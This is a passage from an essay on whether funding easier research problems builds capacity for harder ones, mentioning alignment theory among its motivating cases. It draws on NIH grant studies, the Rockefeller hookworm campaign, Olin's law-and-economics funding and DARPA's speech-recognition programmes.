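Even with this correction, similarity mattered much more than money. The average chance of a scientist applying to a given call was about 5.5 in 10,000. In one version of the estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised that chance by 17.5 in 10,000, while a one-standard-deviation increase in money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. The effect of similarity was concentrated among scientists who were already very close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020),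 a summary of the study, being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers used these figures to work out how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic. The abstract of the 2018 draft, which appears in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that moving a scientist by one standard deviation in topic similarity would take four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a fairly small change of topic. Myers's example is a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a natural next project. Testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys, is about one standard deviation less similar, and the scientist would need roughly four times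 the expected funding to be equally willing to do it.

This price does not apply directly to funding outside medicine. It reflects the cost of laboratory equipment, single pieces of which often cost more than $100,000, as well as the scientist's knowledge and preferences, and the estimate does not separate these. The price may be too high for a mathematician who starts working on alignment theory, since he or she needs no new laboratory equipment. But it may also be too low, because moving from a Zika vaccine to another vaccine is a much smaller change of topic than some alignment funders hope for.

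In their first year, the NIH's targeted grants were about 8% larger than open ones in the same research area, not four times as large, by one of Myers's estimates. Applicants to targeted calls were also more likely to win. *The Economics of Science* (Myers 2024), a set of lecture slides, explains these advantages as compensation for changing topics. If scientists could change topics without any difficulty, they would apply to the targeted calls until these were no better than the open competitions. The compensation can stay small as long as a call needs only a few dozen applicants and can find them among scientists working on similar topics.

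In the published paper, Myers also concludes that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for them. Comparing winners with losers, Myers found that targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open ones, with no clear difference in the standing of the journals. So a patron can direct research without getting less of it. But part of the benefit came from who applied, not from scientists becoming more productive when they changed direction. Myers also limits the conclusion to the scale at which the NIH was using such calls. A patron who wanted half of a field to move would have to recruit scientists whose work was much further from the topic.

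### Whether scientists stayed with the new topic

What scientists do after the money stops matters a great deal to a stepping-stone funder, because if they return to their old topics, the funder has bought some papers but hardly any capacity. Accounts of Myers's findings differ on whether this happens. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019), a summary of the draft, reports that many scientists returned to their main interests when the award ended. It also quotes the draft's expectation that lasting change would require much larger and more sustained investment. In the 2024 slides, however, Myers asks whether the redirections are persistent and answers "yes".

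Myers's later answer deserves more weight than somebody else's summary of a draft, but the two accounts may be closer than they look. The appendix to the published paper measures how similar winners' publications were to the topic of the call over the five years after the award decision. Dinerstein says targeted grants typically last four years, so the scientists still had the money for most of that period, and papers often appear a year or more after the work behind them. Persistence over those five years is therefore good evidence that winners did the work they had promised, but weak evidence about what they would be doing in year ten.

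High switching costs can also help a patron. In a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which Myers summarises in the slides, a scientist divides a fixed amount of effort between two technologies, only the first of which can be sold now. Work on the first pays off immediately. Work on the second pays off only if demand later shifts to it and nobody else has overtaken the scientist's improvement by then. If the chance of a shift is *p* and the chance of being overtaken is *v*, each successful improvement to the second technology pays off with probability (1 − *v*) × *p*.

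Society gains from the improvement even if a rival overtakes it, because the rival builds on it. A planner acting for everyone would therefore put more effort into the unsellable technology than individual scientists do, and the gap grows as competition gets stronger. Switching costs counteract this gap by keeping some people in unfashionable areas that may turn out to matter. These costs make it expensive to move researchers to a hard problem later, but they would also help to keep researchers there if they had started on it. This is an argument for paying some people to work on the hard problem directly, provided that they can make enough progress to stay.

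### Where the results of grants end up

Research results are less tied to their original topic. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay and colleagues (2019) looked for patents that pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies would not have obtained without NIH funding. They divided research by disease, scientific area and year, so one unit might be work on cell signalling in cancer in a single year.

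A simple comparison would have been misleading, because the NIH may put money where discoveries are already likely. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by using a feature of the agency's rules. Reviewers give each application a score, but the decision to fund it depends on its rank among competing applications. Suppose two applications receive the same score, but one is funded because it faced weaker competitors. Its research area then has extra money for reasons that have little to do with the area's promise, so any extra patents are more likely to result from the money.

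They also had to decide which patents to connect with which grants. Some patents come directly from researchers with NIH money, and others cite papers that the NIH paid for. Azoulay and colleagues added a looser link, from a grant to its publications, then to other publications on similar subjects, and then to patents. This can pick up influence that no citation records, but it relies on the similarity being meaningful.

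About 30% of NIH grants produced research that a company patent later cited. Each extra $10 million in funding led to two to three more company patents, about half of which concerned a different disease from the one the money was for. These are spillovers, since the NIH did not choose to fund one disease in order to help with others.

Half is a large share, but it doesn't mean that a patron can solve a particular problem by funding a different one. Suppose a $40 million programme leads to ten patents, five of them on other diseases. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres, most of them focused on diseases. If those five patents were spread evenly over the other 26, each would get about 0.2 of a patent. Diseases that share biology with the funded one would probably get more. But the patron would need to know in advance which diseases those were, and would still have to compare the spillovers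 with what $40 million could achieve if spent directly on the disease it cared about.

Aslan and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in publications. They compared the research categories of NIH grants with those of the resulting papers. For example, if a diabetes grant led to a paper on both diabetes and kidney disease, kidney disease would be an unexpected category. Some categories overlap so much that a mismatch between them means little. After adjusting for this, they found that 58% of publications still had at least one category that the grant did not.

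Papers from targeted calls were slightly more likely to have an unexpected category, even though such calls have stated objectives. The difference was small and may partly reflect the kind of topic that the NIH chooses for these calls. Still, narrowing the purpose of a grant did not stop its results from being relevant to other subjects. The measure does not show that anyone used those results, because a paper can belong to the kidney disease category without helping any kidney researchers. Coburn and colleagues (2024), who studied funding for four diseases, also found spillovers between diseases.

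Spillovers occur outside medicine too. In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly-Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied grants from the US Department of Energy to small companies, which the department typically asks to invent something specific. Some states add 25–100% to the federal award, so companies with similar projects receive different amounts depending on where they are. Myers and Lanahan used this variation to estimate how many patents the money produced, including patents by other companies and in other technologies. Tracing the effects only through citations would have missed about half of the spillovers.

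Subsurface Insights, a company in Myers's slides, first received money to monitor contaminated ground and later supplied companies that store heat in underground water. In this case the people moved along with the method, but the new customers needed much the same information as the old ones about what was happening underground.

A historian who finds no reference to the easier work in later papers on the harder problem may be overlooking a real influence. But a funder can't claim every later success as a spillover that went uncited. Myers and Lanahan could estimate the half of the spillovers that citations missed only because they had a comparison group, and a single case history rarely has one.

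### Why results travel more easily than people

These findings are compatible because a result can be applied in a new area by people who already work there, so nobody has to make a large pivot. When a company uses a cancer paper to develop a treatment for arthritis, the cancer researcher can keep working on cancer. Someone who works on arthritis reads the paper, or another that builds on it, and already has the training, equipment and contacts to use the result.

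A researcher who changes topic has to acquire all those things. A paper can also reach many fields at once, and a spillover occurs if even one reader finds it useful. Methods and data should therefore carry over more often than talent. A funder who judges an easier programme by how many of its alumni now work on the harder problem may underestimate its contribution, particularly if it produced good tools.

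This also means that someone has to be able to recognise and use the results. Most major diseases have large research communities, so there is usually someone who can recognise what a finding is worth. plex describes superintelligence theory as having roughly a few dozen specialists, so spillovers into it could be much rarer than the NIH figures suggest, even if the methods were suitable. A patron who expects near-term work to help with a harder problem therefore has a reason to support at least a small group on the harder problem from the beginning. Its members could notice useful results and tell the larger field what they need.

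If a grant mainly produces a tool that other people can use, the funder may not need its recipients to change topics. If it mainly produces a trained person, the pivot penalty and Myers's estimates become more relevant, and the funder should probably budget for the change of topic instead of assuming it will happen.

### Distance and difficulty

None of these studies measured how hard a problem was. An immunologist who has spent ten years on a vaccine for a virus that hardly changes might start on one for HIV, which mutates so fast that vaccines have repeatedly failed. If the immunologist cited the same journals as before, the measured pivot would be close to zero even though the new problem is far harder. Another researcher might move a long way to an easier problem. The pivot penalty is therefore a penalty for distance, and it would affect stepping-stone funding only where the harder problem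 is also far from the researcher's earlier work.

An intermediate problem might even reduce the distance. In the two-journal example, if an author's ten past citations all went to virology, a paper citing only immunology would have a pivot of 1. If the author first wrote a paper with ten citations to each journal, that paper would have a pivot of about 0.29. The author's past citations would then be 20 to virology and 10 to immunology, and a paper citing only immunology would have a pivot of about 0.55. This is the most favourable reading of the data for stepping-stone funding, since the right easier problem would split one large move into two smaller ones. But this is only arithmetic, and the main comparison, between small and large pivots, does not show whether people who moved in stages did better in the end than people who moved all at once.

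Patents and citations are also poor measures of success on a hard problem. A patent for a second disease may concern a minor symptom that was easy to treat, and a highly cited paper may make no progress on the central question. Even together, the spillover and pivot studies do not show whether people trained on an easy problem later solve a harder one.

Testing whether work on an easier problem builds capacity for a harder one would require following two similar groups of new researchers, one starting on each problem, and comparing their contributions to the harder problem after perhaps 15 years. Career records can show who moved between problems, but not whether the easier start helped, because people who choose the harder problem at 25 may differ from those who don't. A funder with more good applicants than places could instead assign the starting problems by lottery, although applicants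 would have to be willing to accept either.

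## Hookworm control and law and economics as ways to build institutions

An institution can keep working on a problem after its founding grant ends and its first staff leave, which makes institutions attractive to a patron who expects a harder problem to take decades. Two American patrons used an easier subject to build them. John D. Rockefeller funded a hookworm campaign whose leaders hoped it would lead southern states to set up public health services. The John M. Olin Foundation funded economics in law schools because it wanted conservative ideas to have more influence on American law.

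### Why the Rockefeller campaign chose hookworm

Hookworm larvae live in soil contaminated with human faeces and usually enter the body through bare feet. The adult worms feed on blood in the intestine. They seldom kill anyone directly, but they stunt children's growth and cause extreme fatigue. In 1909 Rockefeller gave $1 million to create the Rockefeller Sanitary Commission for the Eradication of Hookworm Disease, which worked in eleven southern states until it closed at the end of 1914.

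Despite the name, the Commission's leaders did not expect to eradicate hookworm. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, they saw hookworm as an "opening wedge" that would prompt governments to develop a public health service. In 1910 only four of twelve southern states had a health board with any real legal power or even a budget, and the counties were even less organised.

Hookworm suited this purpose because people could see both the problem and the cure. A visitor to a county fair could look through a microscope at the eggs in a stool sample, and the standard treatment, thymol and Epsom salts, worked within a day. The disease does not pass directly from person to person, so demonstrations were safe. Privies that kept hookworm eggs out of the soil also reduced more dangerous diseases such as typhoid.

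Wickliffe Rose, who directed the Commission, stated the plan most clearly in 1915, when he wrote that a health administration organised to deal with hookworm became better at protecting people from every other controllable disease. The Commission had closed by then, so this could be hindsight. But its bylaws had already made state governments the units it would organise. Hiratai (2018), in *A Drive for Community Health Work*, also finds that Rockefeller and his adviser Frederick Gates agreed from the start that the money should end in 1914, because they wanted to give the states an incentive to improve their own health administration rather than run it for them. Rockefeller therefore had the larger goal of better state health administration at the time, and chose the easier problem of hookworm partly to reach it.

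### From travelling clinics to county health officers

The Commission asked each state to appoint a director, usually one of its own health officials, who then appointed three field directors and laboratory staff. Rose insisted that they were all officers of the state board of health, and few residents would have noticed the Rockefeller name. This was partly to avoid giving offense, because many southerners distrusted northern charity and took talk of a "germ of laziness" as an insult. It also meant that the people who learned to run the campaign already worked for the state boards, which were supposed to continue it.

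In *War on the Hookworm* (1912), the head of the Texas campaign listed its tasks as finding out where the infection was, getting people treated and stopping the pollution of the soil. He called all of this work educational because everyone treated would teach their neighbours.

At first the Commission left treatment to local doctors, many of whom doubted that the disease was serious and refused to report cases. In December 1910 the Commission's staff opened a temporary clinic, called a dispensary, in Columbia, Mississippi, where they examined people and treated them on the spot. Rose had been sure that nobody would come, but so many people did that dispensaries became the campaign's main method. Each one stayed for six to eight weeks and then moved on. Before it arrived, staff asked churches, mill owners, women's clubs and newspapers to encourage people to attend.

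Counties had to pay local expenses such as drugs, specimen tins and printing. This slowed the campaign, and some refused. But Benjamin Washburn, a field inspector in North Carolina, recalled that working through existing agencies encouraged county commissioners to set aside money for health work, "a thing they had never done before".

Dispensaries left no permanent staff behind, and Watson Rankin, the secretary of North Carolina's board of health, wanted every county to have a full-time health officer. In 1910 Rose agreed to help set up a permanent health board with such an officer in Guilford County. The officer inspected schools, taught people how to avoid typhoid, disinfected buildings and recorded births and deaths. Rankin then urged Rose to fund more of this work. He thought the $20,000 a year the Commission was spending in North Carolina would produce a demonstration "ten times more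 valuable" if spent on local health work instead of dispensaries.

Gates, who chaired the Commission, saw only a weak link between county officers and hookworm, and wanted to move on to the Caribbean, Latin America and Asia. Rose kept encouraging the county work anyway. In 1913 he chose John Ferrell, the North Carolina director and an ally of Rankin, as his assistant. A pilot project on Knotts Island, North Carolina, eliminated hookworm there and brought typhoid and malaria under control, which helped persuade Rose's superiors. The new Rockefeller Foundation took over the Commission's work and began formally supporting county health work in 1916.

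The Archive Center says the Commission spent most of its budget helping counties hire full-time officers, but the letters Hiratai quotes suggest that this support came later and that Rose had to fight for it. The letters also show that the programme moved towards the harder goal, the opposite of agenda drift, because local officials working inside it wanted that goal. Hiratai thinks Rockefeller's support would have ended with the Commission if its director had been Charles Stiles, a zoologist who had campaigned against hookworm for years but seemed interested only in that disease.

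### What grew out of the campaign

By 1939 more than 1,370 American counties had full-time health directors, up from a handful thirty years earlier. Rose and Ferrell went on to run the Foundation's international health work, and the director of the Tennessee campaign became head of that state's health board. Ferrell's ten-point plan for hookworm became the model for campaigns against malaria, yellow fever and tuberculosis. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, the Foundation also became convinced that a school of public health was necessary because the campaign had been short of trained staff. The Johns Hopkins School of Hygiene and Public Health opened in 1918.

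It is harder to say how many of the 1,370 counties would have had health directors without Rockefeller's money. Jefferson County, Kentucky, had set up a health department with its own funds before the campaign began. In 1911 the US Public Health Service started another in Yakima County, Washington, to control typhoid.

The timing also suggests that federal money was responsible for much of the growth in county health boards. Hiratai reports that 748 counties had set up boards by the end of 1932, but 176 of these were not operating, mostly because of the Great Depression. If the remaining 572 are comparable with the 1939 count, more than half of the later total appeared after 1932. In the *Social Security Act of 1935*, Congress authorised $8 million a year for state and local health services, whereas the Foundation had spent about $2.7 million on rural health in total by 1939.

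The same figures allow a rough check on whether Rockefeller's support made county boards more durable. Of the 442 boards the Foundation had helped, 109 (about 25%) had stopped operating, compared with 67 of the other 306 (about 22%). The Foundation may have chosen poorer counties, in which case similar survival would be a good result. But there is no sign here that its support protected boards once local revenue collapsed.

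The campaign may have mattered more for its influence on the federal decision. In 1935 Surgeon General Hugh Cumming told Congress that federal aid for this work was "well-tried ground", in testimony that appears in the Social Security Administration's *Economic Security Act*. He was referring to the government's own experiments, so Rockefeller does not deserve all the credit. In 1939 the Surgeon General credited the Foundation with helping to keep local health services going long enough to prove their value, though this statement comes from the Foundation's own bulletin for its trustees.

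The county departments seem to have saved lives. Hoehn Velasco (2016), in *Explaining Declines in US Rural Mortality, 1910-1933*, compared changes in death rates between counties that opened a department and counties that did not. A new department prevented about two infant deaths per 1,000 births, and about eight per 1,000 among Black infants. Older children and adults benefited only slightly. Noghanibehambari and Fletcher (2026), in *Early Life Healthcare Access and Later-Life Mortality*, linked death records to the 1940 census and found that people lived one to four months longer if a department had opened in their county before they were born or when they were very young. Both estimates cover departments regardless of who paid for them. They suggest that the larger goal was worth reaching, but they don't show that a patron had to start with hookworm to reach it.

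### The places and people that the campaign missed

The Commission never had the time or money to reach every county, and it met strong resistance. *The Rockefeller Sanitary Commission and Hookworm in the American South* (Elman, McGuire and Wittman, 2014) shows that these limits affected which kinds of counties it surveyed and treated, and that this selection reduced its potential effect on the disease. By the end of 1914, 99% of counties in North Carolina had contributed money for dispensaries, compared with 53% in Arkansas and about a quarter in five other states.

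Arkansas had no working health board until 1913, so its director did not have a list of doctors to send pamphlets to. Rockefeller and Gates had wanted to help the "slower" states, but Hiratai finds that states with an established health bureaucracy benefited most. This finding also weakens the case that the campaign caused the county services that followed, since those states were probably the most likely to develop them anyway.

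Relying on local governments also built racial inequality into the new services. Southern states had taken the vote from most Black citizens, so white officials decided whether a county paid for a dispensary. The dispensaries treated Black patients, but the Commission appointed no Black doctors in any state. Ferrell had suggested hiring one in 1910, partly because he could pay a Black doctor less, and Hiratai found no answer in Rose's later letters. John Kenney, a doctor at the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama, made a similar request to the director there. The campaign gave only white doctors the experience that prepared them to run permanent health agencies.

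Black-led organisations were building health services at the same time. Black women founded the Atlanta Neighborhood Union in 1908. It opened a clinic in 1915, and by 1930 thousands of people relied on its clinics for basic care. A patron who wanted public health services for the whole South could have supported groups like this alongside the state boards. The larger fall in deaths among Black infants suggests that county departments later reached some Black families, who had more to gain because their children were dying at higher rates.

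Hookworm became much rarer but did not disappear. A 2017 study in rural Alabama, cited in *Parasitic Infection Surveillance in Mississippi Delta Children*, found it in 19 of 55 stool samples. *Surveillance for Soil-Transmitted Helminths in High-Risk County, Mississippi, USA* reports no infections among 277 children in one county, so the remaining cases may be concentrated in a few places with very poor sanitation.

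### Whether the campaign kept children in school

In 2007 the economist Hoyt Bleakley published evidence that treating hookworm had large benefits of its own. If the campaign worked, places with the most hookworm should have improved the most after it began. Suppose school enrolment rose from 60% to 72% in a heavily infected area and from 70% to 76% in a lightly infected one. The first area gained 12 percentage points and the second gained 6, so the campaign's estimated effect would be the difference, 6 points. This estimate assumes that both areas would have gained equally without the campaign.

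Bleakley found that enrolment, attendance and literacy rose faster in the areas that had started with more hookworm. People from those areas who grew up after the campaign also seemed to earn more as adults.

Roodman (2017), in *Replication and Reanalysis of Bleakley (2007)*, rebuilt the data from the original sources and added census samples about 100 times larger. The larger samples clearly showed that schooling in the heavily infected areas had begun to catch up before the campaign. In the example above, if the first area had also gained 6 points on the second in the previous decade, there would be no reason to credit the campaign with the later 6. Incomes were converging too, but the convergence began earlier and lasted longer than Bleakley's explanation predicts. Roodman found no convincing sign that it sped up when the campaign should have taken effect.

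Roodman could not obtain Bleakley's original data and code. Bleakley later thanked him in *Bleakley Hookworm Corrigenda* for questions that exposed ambiguities in the original paper. Roodman's version is probably more reliable, because it uses far more data and anyone can check it. Treatment may still have helped many children, but census records do not separate its effect from a change that was already under way. The evidence that the campaign helped build county health departments is stronger, so they may well have been its main achievement.

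### Why Olin paid for law and economics

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to predict how people will respond to legal rules and to judge whether the results are good. A scholar of bankruptcy law might ask, for example, what it costs creditors to wait for their money. Douglas Baird, who later became dean of the University of Chicago Law School, joked that he got tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. The story comes from Muehlhauser's summary of *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), a history by the political scientist Steven Teles. Baird also remembered articles that a major law review accepted within four days of his having the idea. The subject was highly tractable because few people had yet applied economics to most areas of law.

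Law and economics was also respectable. James Piereson, who ran the Olin Foundation for many years, explained that a law school dean would have rejected money for conservative constitutional law but would be much more open to law and economics. He thought the subject was neutral in itself but tended to lead people towards free markets and limited government. He was speaking in retrospect, but the foundation's many other grants to conservative causes leave little doubt about its wider aim.

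The law professor Henry Manne had already developed most of the kinds of programme a patron could fund. He organised economics courses lasting several weeks for law professors, a similar programme for federal judges, and fellowships for economists to take law degrees. He also set up the first law and economics centre at a law school, in Miami. That centre inspired Olin to start funding programmes at elite law schools in the early 1980s. Once schools such as Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, others felt pressure to keep up, and eight more, including Stanford and Columbia, started Olin programmes between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to build up the subject between 1985 and 1989.

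Sixteen of the 33 Olin fellows went on to academic jobs, mostly in law schools. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of Manne's courses. Those judges included Clarence Thomas, who became one of the Supreme Court's most conservative justices, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who became one of its most liberal, so attending a course did not make someone a conservative.

Conservative patrons had also tried a more direct approach, which offers a rough comparison. They paid for regional law firms to fight cases on conservative principles, but the firms depended on local businessmen, who dropped those principles whenever government intervention suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised this work in a report for another conservative patron, the Scaife Foundation. He wanted patrons to concentrate on a long intellectual struggle in the universities instead of easily measured activities,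 such as filing arguments in other people's court cases. Many foundations took his advice and supported a second generation of law firms, as well as the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers. These did much better. So law and economics succeeded while the direct approach was failing, but the direct approach also worked after its patrons reorganised it.

### How the training affected judges

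The judges who took Manne's course may have already liked its ideas, so attendance alone is weak evidence of its influence. In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu compared each judge's decisions before and after the two-week course, using judges who had not attended to account for general trends. They linked attendance records to published opinions from the federal appeals courts and to about a million criminal sentences from the district courts. Courts assign most cases more or less at random, so judges are unlikely to have simply received different cases after the course.

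After attending, judges used more economic language in their opinions and reached more conservative verdicts in economic cases. They ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave longer criminal sentences. Some judges may have signed up because their views were already changing, and this kind of comparison cannot fully rule that out. Still, this is unusually good evidence that a patron's agenda influenced the courts, because it comes from judges' decisions rather than counts of centres or graduates.

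Scholars took up Olin's agenda less completely. Muehlhauser notes that many people in law and economics lean left or just want law to rest on better evidence, although the field still leans right overall. A patron can't tell a tenured professor what to conclude. Olin had chosen the subject because universities respected it, and they would have respected it less if the foundation had been able to dictate its findings. The foundation probably had to accept some loss of control over the agenda.

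### What the two campaigns had in common

Both patrons placed people in organisations that did not depend on the patron to exist and had their own reasons to continue the work. State boards and counties wanted less disease, and law schools wanted to keep up with their rivals. A county health officer or a law professor could therefore expect a career in the new field after the patron left. The first conservative law firms lacked this independence from their patrons.

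Both patrons also planned to stop paying. From the start, Rockefeller and Gates's programme had an end date and required local money. By 1931, according to Hoehn Velasco, counties were paying most of the annual cost of about 600 health departments, although 88% of the departments still received some outside money. John Olin wanted his foundation to spend all its money within a generation. It closed in 2005 and left the universities to run its law and economics centres.

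A plan to hand over the work is not enough if nobody can or will take it on. Outside the United States, the Rockefeller Foundation often failed to persuade governments to pay for latrines, and by 1920 it was moving away from hookworm. The county boards that closed during the Depression had a permanent owner, but it had run out of money. Still, a patron who never plans a handover may have to support the field indefinitely, and will not find out whether anyone else values the work enough to continue it.

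The handover also needed someone who remembered its purpose. Gates would have been content to leave the South in 1914, and the county work continued largely because Rose and the state officials kept pressing for it. The Olin Foundation itself kept the wider aim in view and could judge law and economics by its influence on the law as well as by the number of papers.

In both cases, however, people already knew roughly what the harder goal required. Other parts of the country had working health departments, and patrons on the left had shown how to build influence in law schools. The main obstacles were a lack of money, local hostility and a shortage of trained people, which a well-run institution can help to overcome. If a problem is hard because nobody has a method for solving it, an institution can keep working toward the goal for decades without getting closer to it.

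## Whether methods carried over in speech recognition and computer chess

In the early 1970s nobody knew how to make a computer transcribe an ordinary conversation or reason sensibly about many different subjects. Researchers started with easier problems. Speech researchers worked on short sentences spoken in a quiet room, and many artificial intelligence researchers hoped that chess would teach them about reasoning in general. The speech work led to programs that transcribe meetings and phone calls, while the main method used in the chess machine that beat the world champion in 1997 was of limited use for other problems.

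### DARPA's first speech programme

In 1971 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme called Speech Understanding Research. Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing. His advisers recommended a system that could handle 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people, and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund a second five-year project afterwards. DARPA therefore had a harder goal from the start and a plan for moving towards it.

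The advisers thought a system would need many kinds of knowledge, from the acoustics of single sounds to the meaning of whole sentences. Hearsay, a program at Carnegie Mellon University, had a separate module for each kind, as Huang, Baker and Reddy explain in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014). Baker and Reddy worked on the Carnegie Mellon programs. Another program there, Dragon, relied on a single statistical method, the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a chain of hidden states, such as the successive sounds in a word. The model assigns a probability to each step from one state to the next and to each acoustic signal a state might produce. Dragon used these probabilities to look for the most probable words given the recording.

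Suppose a recording fits "flights to Boston" and "flights two Boston" equally well. If "to" follows "flights" 500 times as often as "two" does in the training text, the program will choose "to" without any rules of grammar or facts about travel. Linguists knew that no human language has such a simple structure, and AI researchers doubted that the method could represent meaning, but it turned out to be a good enough approximation.

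Speech recognition programs still needed a way to search through the possible sentences. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word sequences, far too many to compare. Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, introduced beam search, which builds up transcriptions piece by piece and keeps only the most promising. In a simplified version that keeps the best 100 after each word, the program would score 1,000 first words and then 100 × 1,000 continuations for each of the other nine, or about 900,000 in total. Beam search can miss the right sentence if its beginning looks unlikely, but it makes the search small enough to complete.

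Harpy came closest to the programme's targets in 1976 and may have exceeded them. But DARPA and the researchers had not fully agreed at the outset on how to test the systems, and they later argued about the results. Some of DARPA's own managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without funding the second stage. The field already had a reputation for big promises. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had written in 1969 that people who built speech recognisers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".

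Some researchers kept working on speech recognition because a company employed them. James and Janet Baker, who had developed Dragon's approach as graduate students, joined IBM in 1975. Their program at IBM could recognise 1,000 words, but it took about an hour to decode one sentence. They founded their own company, Dragon Systems, in 1982, and DARPA gave it the first of several contracts in 1986. If IBM had also lost interest in 1976, DARPA might have had to train new researchers when it resumed funding speech research.

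### Shared data and a fixed score

DARPA resumed large-scale funding in 1984, according to the National Research Council, though other accounts say 1986. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) credits Charles Wayne, a government programme manager, with restarting the funding by emphasising evaluation. Church and Hestness think no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Wayne's first stint at DARPA began in 1988, according to AI Magazine (2020), so he probably deserves more credit for how the programme worked than for the decision to start it.

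Under this system, research groups trained their programs on shared recordings and then took part in regular tests. A neutral agency, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the tests and scored every program in the same way. The main score was the word error rate:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of words the speaker said. *S* is the number of substitutions, where the program wrote the wrong word, *D* is the number of words it left out, and *I* is the number it added. Suppose somebody says "please show me flights from Denver to Boston on Monday", which is ten words, and the program writes "please show me the flights from Denver to Austin Monday". It added "the", replaced "Boston" with "Austin" and left out "on", so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 30%.

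The formula gives the three mistakes equal weight, although only one of them would send the traveller to the wrong city. The score was still useful, because nobody could argue about it afterwards as they had in 1976. Funders could see whether the programs were improving, and researchers could tell within hours whether an idea had helped.

Many researchers disliked the arrangement at first. Some compared it to being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested repeatedly. But people who had objected to two official tests a year were soon scoring their own programs every hour. Groups that received no DARPA money joined too, because they found taking part so valuable. Good techniques spread quickly, since everyone could see who had the best score and learn how they had got it.

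### From read sentences to telephone calls

DARPA and NIST kept making the test speech harder. In the first of the new tests, people read prepared sentences aloud. In the next, which ran from 1990 to 1994, programs had to answer questions about air travel. Ward explains in *Evaluation of the CMU ATIS System* that this was difficult for the Carnegie Mellon program because ordinary users made up their own questions. They received no vocabulary or list of sentences, so their speech was not fluent and they could use any words or grammar.

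Meanwhile, the vocabulary for read speech was growing. *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program*, by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, describes tests in late 1992 and early 1993 in which people read aloud from the Wall Street Journal and the recognizers had vocabularies of 5,000 to more than 20,000 words. A tutorial at the AI conference IJCAI (2015) dates the broadcast news programme to 1995–1999 and the next one, which added conversation, to 2002–2005. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* included both news and telephone conversation from its first round in 2002.

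Error rates in speech recognition fell on each kind of speech, but were much higher on the next, harder kind. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* (1994) reports that they had dropped more than fivefold in a decade, and says that shared recordings and standard tests were important to the improvement. By the mid-1990s the best programs got about 7% of words wrong when people read business news aloud in quiet conditions, but more than 40% in telephone conversations. In 2003 the most accurate system in NIST's evaluation had an error rate of 20.4% on telephone conversation. A year later IBM had reduced this to 16.1% on the same recordings, using new techniques and about ten times as much training data. In 2016 Microsoft reported 5.9% on a well-known set of telephone calls, about the same as professional transcribers. The recordings otherwise differed between tests, so the figures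 are only roughly comparable, but the improvement on conversation is too large to be explained by the choice of test.

Progress on the tests was a poor guide to how well a program would work elsewhere. Speech researchers had a rule of thumb that error rates were two to four times as high in real use as in evaluations. According to an article published by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, Microsoft's 2016 result held for adult native speakers of American English with good microphones and ordinary topics, but people on a video call with several non-native speakers could still follow the discussion much better than transcription software could. Microsoft's researchers had themselves said that matching people on one test didn't mean matching them everywhere.

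### What lasted from the speech programmes

The people carried over most clearly. Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT and BBN all took part in the 1970s programme and returned in the 1980s. In 1997 Dragon Systems released a dictation program that transcribed continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, more than twice what Roberts had wanted in 1971. This came 26 years later, so a funder who judged the work at the end of its first grant, as DARPA did, would have missed most of the benefit.

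The datasets and the habit of common evaluation have lasted even longer. Church and Hestness point out that shared tasks and public rankings are now common in computer vision and other areas of machine learning. Speech researchers still use the same error measure, word error rate. In *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound*, Wright (2025) compared current systems by this measure and by how well they identified who was speaking, and found only small differences. Wright also examined hallucinations, passages that nobody spoke, in OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. Word error rate counts these only as added words, even though a fluent invented sentence could mislead a reader more than a few obvious slips.

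The statistical models did not last as long. Until about 2010, most leading systems combined hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures, which are simple statistical descriptions of how each sound varies. Researchers then replaced the Gaussian mixtures with neural networks and got far fewer errors. Huang and colleagues explain that researchers at first kept the hidden Markov models so they could keep using techniques from earlier decades. Later systems such as Whisper dropped those models too and use one large network to turn sound into text. But Whisper can still choose its words with beam search, the method used in Harpy.

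Constant testing may have delayed the change to neural networks. The National Research Council warned in 1999 that quickly adopting whatever scored best might have narrowed the range of approaches, and it reported critics who thought DARPA had come to neglect basic research. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* discussed neural networks as a research direction in 1994, some sixteen years before they took over. But the networks needed much more data and computing power than anyone had in 1994, so a more adventurous funder might not have brought the change much sooner. The shared tests probably helped at the end by making it obvious that the networks were better.

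The programme's goal also narrowed. In 1971 it was to understand speech, and the advisers' target was to get the meaning right. By 1989 some researchers thought that understanding language was the main barrier to a complete system, and that recognition had advanced partly because it was well defined. The travel task required programs to find the right flight information, but later tests mostly measured transcription, so the agenda drifted somewhat even in this favourable case.

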